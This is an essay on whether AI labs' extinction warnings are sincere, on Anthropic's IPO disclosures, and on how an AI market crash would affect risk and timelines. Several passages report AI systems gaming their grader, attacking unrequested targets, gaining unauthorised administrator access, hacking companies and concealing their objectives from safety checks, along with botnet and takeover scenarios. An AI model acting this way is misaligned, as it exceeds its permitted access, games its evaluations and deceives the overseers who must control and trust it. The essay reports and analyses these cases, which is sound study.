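Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, admits that nobody can read Amodei neutrally. People who trust him see a responsible leader, and people who think he is a huckster see "more hucksterdom". The critics make this worse when they combine their arguments. Kayser-Bril says that companies talk about extinction to avoid regulation, while Karpf says that Amodei calls for regulation because it helps his company. Each could be right, but a theory that treats both avoiding laws and asking for them as proof of self-interest can't fail. To test it, each side has to commit itself to something that the other would not expect:

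| Evidence | If the warnings are mainly a sales pitch | If the people who warn mean it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Employees praise the company's safety work | Some resign, or criticise the company in public |
| Statements under legal liability | Claims become vaguer once investors can sue | Claims stay, and facts support them |
| Lobbying | The company wants voluntary rules and protection from lawsuits | The company wants binding rules and accepts liability |
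| Costly actions | The company gives up nothing it would miss | The company accepts delays and lost sales |

These are only tendencies, since a sincere company may still hire cautious lawyers and a cynical one may make a small sacrifice to protect its reputation. A good result for Anthropic would show that its leaders believe in the danger, but they could still be wrong about it.

### A resignation and an essay

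In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. He expected readers to dismiss the warning as marketing, and wrote that "This is not a marketing stunt" and that the people building AI truly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

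Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hinton found Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% reasonable.

This would be very strange advertising for a company about to list its shares. Investors might like to hear that a product is powerful, but they would hardly like to hear a senior employee say that the company doesn't know how to control it. Coxon's resignation is good but imperfect evidence that he meant what he said. He presumably gave up his salary and any shares still to come, about ten weeks before the company went public, but people who leave a company can often keep the shares they have already earned. Neither man's sincerity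 is much evidence of the executives' motives.

Within days, Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which argued that companies must make AI more capable at a slower rate. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that, at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

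His plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and the other two parts depended on rivals and governments.

Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Anthropic was winning the race at the time, had just finished two profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. A coordinated slowdown also helps whoever is in front, because it gives rivals less chance to catch up. Amodei said one benefit of the plan was that developers could do safety work "without sacrificing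 commercial advantage". Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai similarly see Anthropic's initiative as part of a longer effort to strengthen its market position with a story about safety.

Karpf's best objection is that the evaluators may not be independent, which is a strong reason to distrust them but a much weaker reason to doubt the warning. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much, without that power. If they earn a fifth of what the employees beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same, their money will probably come from funders who are deeply invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001.

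### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must give to potential buyers of its shares. In it the company said that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had already reported this wording four weeks earlier.

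The law holds a prospectus to a stricter standard than an advertisement. American courts tolerate vague boasts in advertising because they assume that no sensible buyer relies on them. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) falls under the Securities Act of 1933. Section 11 lets buyers sue for their losses if the document contains a false statement about something important, or omits a fact they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and the company can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too.

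An investor can sue Anthropic over a danger it left out, but will hardly ever win money over a listed danger that never arrived. Lawyers therefore list almost every danger they can think of. The sentence about existential risk shows that Anthropic's lawyers thought it unwise to leave the subject out, but it shows little about how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

The length of the warnings is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. But many of Anthropic's risk factors concern ordinary problems such as keeping key staff and buying enough computing power. A comparison in Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words and Quantinuum's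 at 50,400, although Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which are not generally seen as a threat to human survival.

Statements about what has already happened are better evidence, because a false one would expose the company to lawsuits. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights another admission, that the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.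 Anthropic expects that this may make it harder to measure how well they are aligned. The company is telling customers that its product may be hiding something, even if the admission can also be read as a boast about clever models.

Critics still see benefits to the company. Once Anthropic has disclosed a danger, investors will find it harder to complain later that they weren't told. The prospectus also contains a letter in which the founders write that to build AI "is to harness cognition itself" and present the company as a means of avoiding AI's dangers. Ortutay observes that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's main selling point. Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the harms appear only as possible costs to shareholders. Chakravorti found one passing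 mention of people relying too much on AI and none of people losing their skills. The law requires this focus on shareholders because a prospectus exists to protect buyers, but it means that the 93 pages of risks do not assess the danger to everyone else.

Public warnings can also hurt a company in court. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". A company that has said for years that its product could be catastrophic can't easily claim that it didn't foresee the harm.

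If talk of extinction raised the value of Anthropic's shares, its prospectus should have emphasized it. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who thinks AI may well kill everyone, read the document closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. That suggests Anthropic expected talk of extinction to put investors off. The downplaying also fits the prediction that claims become vaguer under legal liability, so this part of the test gives each side some support.

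A worse problem for Anthropic is that its business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, is barely compatible with what Amodei has written. Mowshowitz says the core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if this failed. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that this process "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Investors were clearly paying for the plan. They bought $81.3 billion of shares in November, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). It isn't possible to tell from the sale alone whether they bought because of the warnings or in spite of them.

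### What the company asked for and what it gave up

In June, before Coxon resigned, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A day earlier, OpenAI had published a report arguing for a different approach, in which democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also wrote, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal AI law should not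 protect a company from lawsuits when it fails to take reasonable care.

The regulatory-distraction theory predicts nearly the opposite. State laws and lawsuits are two of the main ways Americans can act against the harms AI does now. A company that was using warnings of extinction to escape responsibility for those harms would want Congress to override the states and limit its liability. Karpf's suspicion is harder to dismiss. He says that Amodei has only ever supported rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring tests that Anthropic already carries out and its rivals would have to start. A company also risks little by making a proposal until Congress is about to vote on it.

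In the same essay, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, and Amodei said that no security incident had forced the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up about half of it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of that time the company would have needed anyway.

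Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The law Amodei proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have regarded the promises as a serious cost, though share prices move for many reasons.

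Its dispute with the American military was more expensive. In February 2026, Nolan writes, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to permit all lawful uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a national security risk, and the two sides were still in court in the autumn. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose customers over a principle, but the principle wasn't mainly about extinction. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* relays a report that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. It also says that Anthropic loosened its safety pledge and said it would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. Anthropic moved some way back from that position when it later accepted a six-week delay.

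OpenAI also lost training time. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause followed an accident and did not come simply from foresight, but Altman, who had been a leading advocate of speeding AI up, then said that companies might have to pace development.

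So the costs are real but modest, at least for people who say that everyone's life is at stake. The harshest criticism of these people comes from others who believe the warnings. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level of ability he fears, in which case the waits would total just 84 days. Häggström and Mowshowitz accept that AI could kill everyone, and they accuse Anthropic of acting as though the danger were much smaller. Their complaint would be surprising if the company's strategy were to exaggerate the danger.

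## The view that price and danger are separate questions

Many people who worry about AI answer the five-step argument by saying that a share can be a terrible investment in something dangerous. Häggström and Mowshowitz fear what AI models might do, and a crash doesn't change what a model can do, so they would have the same complaint about Anthropic if its shares became worthless tomorrow.

The value of a share depends on how much profit a company will make, how soon, and how much of it competitors will take, while the danger from an AI system depends on what it can do and whether anyone can control it. A program that shut down power grids would be very dangerous even if its author gave it away, and a company with a monopoly on tax software could be very valuable without threatening anyone. Greater ability tends to raise both profits and danger, but share prices can also collapse because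 of a price war, higher interest rates or a loan that falls due too early, none of which makes the technology less capable.

Kelsey Piper, a senior writer at Vox, argued in an August 2024 newsletter that the price of AI companies and the danger of AI are separate questions. She was writing after a bad few weeks for AI shares. On 24 July the companies in the Nasdaq 100 had lost a trillion dollars in value, and the New Statesman (2024) asked whether people would remember that day as the start of a crash. People do not remember it that way, and a little over a year later the Bank of England was worried that share prices were too high.

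Piper thought a bust was plausible, since the next models might not solve problems valuable enough to repay training runs that cost billions. But she wrote that, in principle, the argument for taking safety seriously "doesn't depend on the AI hype" of recent years. Her own argument is that nothing rules out AI that reasons as well as people do, and much faster, that it would be so valuable that companies will keep trying to build it, and that releasing it to act on its own would be very dangerous because nobody knows how to supervise it. If a company promises to build such a system and fails, she thinks people should be glad of the extra time. She wrote that even Gary Marcus tended to tell her that superintelligence was possible but would need a new approach.

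Her second premise is partly about money, since fewer people would try to build advanced AI if everyone decided it could never be profitable. But the premise could hold even if OpenAI weren't worth $500 billion, because it requires only that AI be worth having. Armies and governments might also want AI, regardless of what shareholders think.

### Warnings from before the boom

The case for AI risk is much older than the AI investment boom, which suggests that it does not rest on that investment. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that machines would replace people as the dominant beings on Earth. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control." By 1959 I. J. Good was describing an intelligence explosion, which he thought might lead to utopia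 or to human extermination, depending on the machines' goals.

Good had hopes for superintelligent machines as well as fears. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also called such a machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we* points out that people who quote Good almost always leave out both his opening sentence and this condition.

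Muehlhauser's timeline shows that by 1970 Good was asking for an association to study the problem, even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small. He also explained why people might not be able to switch it off. The machine could recommend older men who weren't afraid of losing their jobs as its operators, and later replace them with robots.

The argument took something like its modern form in the 2000s. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake and produce a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It then turns the Earth into paperclip factories. Like Good, he thought the danger deserved serious attention even from people who saw only a small chance of superintelligence arriving soon. He also wanted people to build it "with great care, as soon as possible", which suggests he wasn't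 trying to frighten them. He thought it could help them survive other dangers, such as nanotechnology weapons.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes, wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He said the AI field was known for making huge promises and failing to deliver on them. He argued that AI researchers kept failing because people easily believe they understand AI when they don't, and that the same overconfidence could lead someone to build a powerful system in the mistaken belief that it was friendly. So another round of broken promises would not have reassured him. In *Failure By Affective Analogy* he advises readers to discard bad predictions about AI and not to reason from their failure. This is sound if the predictions were guesses, but if they came from a method that people still use, such as extrapolating from computing power,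 their failure is some evidence against the method.

The argument's age doesn't show that the danger is real, because an old argument can still be wrong. Some people have also been involved in both the warnings and the boom. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that before Sam Altman and Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, they told the two that the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

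### Who keeps the benefit

Value capture is the share of a technology's benefit that its makers and investors keep as profit. It is usually small, which is the main reason an important technology can be a bad investment.

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep of the benefit they create comes from the economist William Nordhaus. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) compared productivity growth with profit margins in American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001. If innovators kept most of the benefit, margins should have been much wider when productivity was growing fast, but they were only slightly wider. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 7% of the benefit in the first year. He assumed, based on how long companies renew their patents, that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy them, which leaves less than 1% after ten years.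 Over an innovation's whole life, after discounting, innovators keep about 2.2% of the benefit, with his estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%. Customers get most of the rest through lower prices.

The 2.2% includes only profits above a normal return on investment, so it doesn't mean that innovators usually lose money, but it does mean that investors who pay in advance for huge extra profits are likely to be disappointed. The figure is also an average over the whole economy, and drug companies, which have strong patents, seem to keep much more.

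Nordhaus used the dot-com years as an example. He imagined a "new economy" of computing and communications companies that made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and became 15% more productive each year, creating about $75 billion of new benefit in the first year. If the companies kept 90% of the benefit, their market value should rise by $5.8 trillion, which is close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7%, which was his own estimate, it should rise by only $410 billion. The calculation is rough, and a footnote gives the higher share as 50%, not 90%, but even 50% is about seven times his estimate.

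The technology is equally productive in both cases. Yet investors who pay $5.8 trillion for profits worth $410 billion should expect to lose about 93% of their money. Technology shares had actually fallen almost 80% from their peak by October 2002, according to the New Statesman. Nordhaus (2005) blamed the bubble on the fallacy named in his title, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*. An alchemist who learns to turn lead into gold may expect to get rich, but gold will be about as cheap as lead once everyone can do it.

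The same arithmetic applies to AI. If all of AI's future benefits are worth $50 trillion today and its makers keep 2.2% of them, their extra profits are worth $1.1 trillion. Investors who expected the makers to keep 10% would have paid $5 trillion and would lose $3.9 trillion. That loss would look like proof that AI had failed, even though everyone else would gain almost $49 trillion.

There are already signs that AI companies may struggle to keep the value they create. The Washington Examiner's *The next bubble to pop* notes that older or specialised models may do many routine business tasks nearly as well as the most advanced ones, at far lower cost. Nordhaus saw a similar problem in the dot-com years, because information is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. The makers of Encyclopaedia Britannica, he noted, had once been safe from imitators because a rival would have needed an army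 of scholars, but by 2004 some digital encyclopedias were free. Cheap copies of a powerful AI model can lower its maker's share price, and they may also increase the danger, since more people then have the same abilities and someone has to watch all of them.

AI might be an exception to Nordhaus's average. A company that used its models to do most of the work of building better ones might gain a lead that nobody could close, and it could then keep a very large share of the benefit. Investors paying today's prices may be betting on an outcome like this. People worried about AI also fear it more than most other outcomes, so in that case a high price and a high danger would go together.

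People who deny that AI is a bubble can still expect investors to lose money. In *No, AI Is Not a Bubble*, Miessler (2025) expects a "bloodbath" of bad AI investments, but also expects AI to displace tens or hundreds of millions of office workers within three to ten years. He denies that AI is a bubble only because he defines a bubble as a false belief with a lot of money behind it. In a later note, he admitted that most people don't use the word that way.

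### How short timelines depend on spending

The independence argument is stronger on whether AI could be dangerous than on when, because AI has improved partly through enormous spending on computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold each year. A single training run already cost about $500 million, and the next generation was expected to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The report warns that if the investments don't bring in revenue, companies may cut back sharply, and AI would then have to improve mainly through better algorithms.

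Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much this matters. They used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It tracks how long a person would take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months.

In their model, AI improves as developers use more computing power for training and as algorithms become more efficient. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. A slowdown in computing power therefore hurts twice, and the model reduces to one line:

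growth rate of task length = constant × growth rate of computing power

If computing power grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 160 working hours) takes a little over seven doublings. Those doublings would take just over four years at the old rate and about eight and a half at half the rate.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the idea on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use much the same algorithms. The length of the tasks the models could complete rose with computing power at a similar rate in both families, though it flattened slightly at the high end, and the researchers didn't consider the test decisive. They then based a projection on OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, AI that completes one-month tasks half the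 time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. OpenAI's forecast didn't include a crash, which could cause longer delays.

But the model by Whitfill and colleagues leaves out the possibility that AI itself speeds up the research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes it. In that paper's model, computing power doubles every six months, and the most advanced AI makes research ten times as fast as AI that can only automate coding, for the same computing power. Getting from the coding AI to the most advanced AI takes about 18 months, and the second half of that progress takes only three. If computing power for research stopped growing at the start, the same progress would take about 32 months under the same equations. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would instead become very slow.

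How much a crash would delay AI therefore depends largely on how much AI can already do to improve itself. The tenfold figure is an assumption. Still, the Bank of England's early signs and Amodei's account of faster progress since the summer of 2026 suggest that AI is now contributing at least a little to its own improvement, so the delays in the 2025 forecast are probably too long. Benjamin Todd, who founded a careers charity that focuses on AI risk, has guessed that his timelines might lengthen by a couple of years if AI share prices halved.

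A fall in share prices also doesn't necessarily mean a fall in spending. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects a crash to drive out shallow investments but the core investments in AI progress to survive. Even if a company halved its spending on chips, it would still be adding to the chips it already has.

### Investment as fuel and as evidence

Some people who expect superintelligence soon use investment as part of their case. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that extrapolated from growth in computing power and predicted data centres costing a trillion dollars. In this argument, investment pays for progress, so progress slows if the money runs out. Other people argue that powerful AI must be close because so many well-informed people are betting on it. To be consistent, they have to count it as evidence against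 their view when those investors sell.

Many members of the effective altruism movement worry about AI. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post on the movement's forum, says that the movement shares the optimism about AI's abilities that is fuelling investment, and that a burst bubble would be "a strong signal that this optimism has been misplaced". That is fair to anyone who relied on investors' judgement. For everyone else, the strength of the signal depends on why the bubble burst. *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, another post on the forum, describes one possible cause. If Nvidia gives OpenAI a dollar and OpenAI gives it back, each can record an extra dollar of revenue without any outside customer buying anything. If investors discovered many such deals, they would learn that demand for AI was weaker than they had thought, but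 would learn much less about what the models could do.

So a burst bubble would affect some claims about AI risk much more than others:

| Claim | Effect of a burst bubble |
| --- | --- |
| AI that outdoes people at most mental work could escape their control, whenever someone builds it | None |
| Someone will probably build such AI within a few decades | Small, since other methods and other sources of money would remain |
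| It will arrive within a few years, because companies keep multiplying their computing power | Large if spending falls, but smaller if AI is speeding up its own development |
| It must be close, because investors are betting on it | Removes the main reason to believe it |
| Today's models can already do serious harm | Almost none, since the models would still exist |

The last claim doesn't require superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport denies that OpenAI or Anthropic can build superintelligent AI, but still thinks the attempt can do damage.

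Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade belongs in the third row, and Good's belongs in the first. Piper expected the public to confuse the two. She thought many people took "AI safety" to mean the claim that superintelligence would arrive within a few years, and would conclude that AI safety had been unnecessary if it didn't. People who put early dates on their warnings have made that mistake easier.

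## The view that the boom, and its end, change the danger

Some people who fear AI think the boom makes the danger worse. They argue that if investors are overpaying for AI, companies are building powerful systems sooner than they could otherwise afford to, which leaves less time to make them safe. On this view, proof that AI is a bubble would be a reason to worry more. People who worry about AI disagree about how a crash would affect the danger. It could slow AI down, but it could also discredit anyone who had warned about AI.

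### How overpaying could raise the risk

Suppose a company can build a data centre for $5 billion and expects it to bring in $6 billion two years later. To investors who require a return of 5% a year, that $6 billion is worth about $5.4 billion today, so they fund the data centre. Investors who require 12% value it at about $4.8 billion and refuse. Optimism has the same effect as a lower required return, because investors who expect $8 billion will fund it even at 12%. In a bubble, companies can therefore build data centres that less optimistic investors would have turned down.

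There is decent evidence that this is happening. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite a Gartner estimate that the AI industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the industry, since a data centre that opens in 2029 will still be earning money in 2031. But even if later revenue closed half the gap, investors would still be $1.7 trillion short of breaking even.

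The extra money may have sped up AI development by less than these sums suggest. Computing power for training has recently grown fivefold a year, so a company with half as much would be only about five months behind. The gap would be larger if more cautious investors had also slowed the growth in spending.

Faster progress is more dangerous only if safety work doesn't speed up with it. If researchers need four years to learn how to control a type of system, and the boom brings that system in three years instead of five, the boom has done great harm, because the system arrives a year before they can control it. An AI company could reply that researchers learn most about control from the newest models, so an extra year with older ones would teach them less than one might expect. Amodei, who has more to gain from speed than almost anyone, still favored going slower.

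Competition could add to the danger by shortening safety tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers to check new models for safety from months to days, and that people who knew the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, doesn't expect companies to restrain themselves, although he accepts that the insiders who raise the alarm are sincere.

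The security failures of 2026 are consistent with this view. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, notes that OpenAI's agents had coordinated for months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that Google announced in September that Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May. These cases show that companies run models they can't fully monitor, but they don't show that investors are to blame, since Google was rich enough to join the race without a bubble.

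A bubble does increase the number of competing AI companies. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year, so Google would have had fewer competitors if investors had been less generous.

Debt might also push companies to release models early. A company that borrowed $20 billion at 8% would owe $1.6 billion in interest each year. If it delayed a finished model six weeks for extra testing, it would pay about $185 million in interest while the model earned nothing. AI companies have borrowed a lot. In October 2025 Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and raised another $30 billion through a joint venture that kept the debt off its balance sheet, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. But the claim that debt leads to early releases still rests on argument alone.

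Shareholders have sometimes pushed companies toward slower AI development instead. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 13% after the company announced $51.4 billion of capital spending and negative free cash flow, despite strong revenue. Those shareholders wanted less spending, which would slow AI down. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei promised delays.

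Pressure to make money can also move effort away from the most advanced research. OpenAI used the name GPT-5 for a model that mainly improved its product, and Leicht took this as a sign that the company wanted to earn money from roughly the abilities its models already had. MacCarthy and Klaus similarly expect slower building to turn developers towards useful applications. But Leicht warns that some of the largest risks come from models that companies use internally, and that people who judge AI by its products will miss those risks.

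The argument also depends on what we compare a bubble with. Overpriced AI is probably more dangerous than AI funded by cautious investors, but a boom that paid off might be worse, because the money would not run out. Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner who has worked with the protest group Stop AI, sees a bubble as the hopeful case because it can burst. He has written that if companies start earning billions from large models, people will be locked into a path to extinction.

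### What a crash would do to AI development

In a 2024 post, Benjamin Todd guessed that his timelines might lengthen by a couple of years if AI shares halved. He reasoned that companies would have less capital and that start-ups without revenue could fail. But a crash would barely change his view of how many resources AI safety deserves. These views are consistent, since someone who expects a dangerous technology in 2032 instead of 2030 still has to prepare for it.

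Todd had about half of his own share portfolio in AI companies, but he thought a crash could come even while AI kept improving. Revenue from AI software had to reach hundreds of billions of dollars within a couple of years to justify what companies were spending on chips, and he thought a single year in which it failed to double might start a sell-off. He calculated from option prices that Nvidia had about a 15% chance of losing more than half its value within a year. Nvidia's shares had fallen 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a halving of the share price doesn't have to stop AI progress.

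The companies most likely to fail are probably the "neoclouds", smaller firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius that rent out computing power. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), shares in both had lost at least half their value in the month after 6 October, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record. But if a neocloud goes bankrupt, its chips will still work, and someone will buy or rent them at a lower price.

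Ellen argued in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, a 2025 post, that a crash would weaken the leading AI developers, but he overlooked its effect on the price of computing power. A reader replied that the owners of data centres would suffer most. Developers can cut spending on training and research at short notice, but data centres that serve customers cost far more and take years to pay for themselves. A slump would therefore leave a surplus of computing power, and the low prices might make up for the money developers lost. If a developer's budget fell by 40% and the price of computing power fell by half, it could buy 20% more than before.

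Ellen called this a solid point and found it worrying. He wrote that the chips would last at least three years, and that researchers who no longer had to produce new language models for investors could use those chips to look for more efficient designs. This should worry critics such as McNamee even more, because if language models are a dead end, a crash could free researchers and chips for work on other approaches.

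The design of many AI data centres makes this more likely. The Harvard economist Shane Greenstein told Transformer that centres built for training would be hard to use for anything else, because their chips suit few tasks and the sites are often far from users. Such centres would therefore be a bargain mainly for people who want to train AI, most of whom would work for companies that already dominate the industry. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, doubts that newcomers could challenge the technology giants with three-year-old chips, since the giants can afford new ones.

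If a crash left fewer developers, they might race less, which would help with safety, but the survivors would have more power. One of Ellen's readers expected that if OpenAI failed, Microsoft would absorb it. Another thought Google had so much money that a crash would hardly threaten it.

Cheap computing power would not last, either. If nobody bought new chips, most of the old ones would be out of date in about three years, and developers would then need investors again. A third reader described how a slump could make itself worse: models stop improving quickly, investors withdraw, companies cut costs, and models improve even more slowly. Transformer pointed out that almost no forecasts of artificial general intelligence allow for a fall in investment. Leicht was less worried about this danger to progress. In 2025, he thought companies had already committed most of the money for the next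 few years of building, and that enough computing power to build artificial general intelligence was arguably on its way.

Which of them is right depends largely on how close powerful AI is. If it is two years away, a crash might hardly delay it, because the chips already exist and would be cheaper to use. If it is ten years away, developers will need several more rounds of investment, and a crash could delay it much longer.

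### Donors who own AI shares

Todd was more worried about what a crash would do to people working on AI safety. Many funders of that work got rich from technology companies. As far as he could tell, Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, still had money in Meta, and other donors owned stakes in Anthropic. Other investments would probably fall along with AI shares, so donors' capital might halve. Todd expected funding to tighten less than in 2023, after the crypto crash had hurt the effective altruism movement, but he still advised organisations to plan for it.

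A donor could avoid some of this by selling AI shares now. If AI shares halved and everything else fell by 20%, a foundation with $10 billion, half of it in AI companies, would have $6.5 billion left. It would have $8 billion if it had moved everything out of AI first. But if AI shares rose tenfold and the rest stayed flat, keeping the shares would leave it with $55 billion, and selling them would leave it with $10 billion. Donors also think safety work will need the most money when AI progress is rapid. Keeping the shares for this reason is called mission hedging. Another advantage is that the foundation would be short of money mainly when AI progress is slower and the danger is further off.

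Some of Todd's readers objected that donors who own AI companies may not want to fund campaigns that would hurt those companies. One compared this to investing in oil while worrying about climate change. Todd said he was uneasy about this too, but he thought perhaps 90% of future returns was too much to give up. The objection is stronger than his answer suggests, because a larger fund is of little use if the donors avoid the most effective ways to spend it.

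These donors fared better in the November 2026 fall in AI shares than Todd had feared. Anthropic went public on 19 November in what Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) called a record-breaking offering, while most other AI shares were falling. Deutscher's *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose again six days later while those of infrastructure companies kept falling. Donors with old stakes in Anthropic are probably richer than they were in the summer, at least on paper. Grants usually lag changes in wealth, so any cut or increase would show up in 2027 at the earliest.

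### Whether a crash would discredit the warnings

Todd also predicted that after a crash people would call safety advocates alarmists, or say they had fallen for another bubble. He didn't think this would be rational, but he expected it to make new policy harder to pass for some years. Falling donations, bad press and low morale could then make each other worse.

Leicht argues that advocates are vulnerable because most experts on advanced AI earned their reputation by correctly predicting that it would improve faster than people expected. In talks with politicians, these experts have stressed the most impressive test results and the largest investments. Politicians keep old memos and would compare them with the news after a crash. Policies that favour AI companies would suffer too, because governments justified quick permits and other help by promising enormous gains. Environmentalists, copyright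 holders and trade unions who had lost fights over these policies would reopen them.

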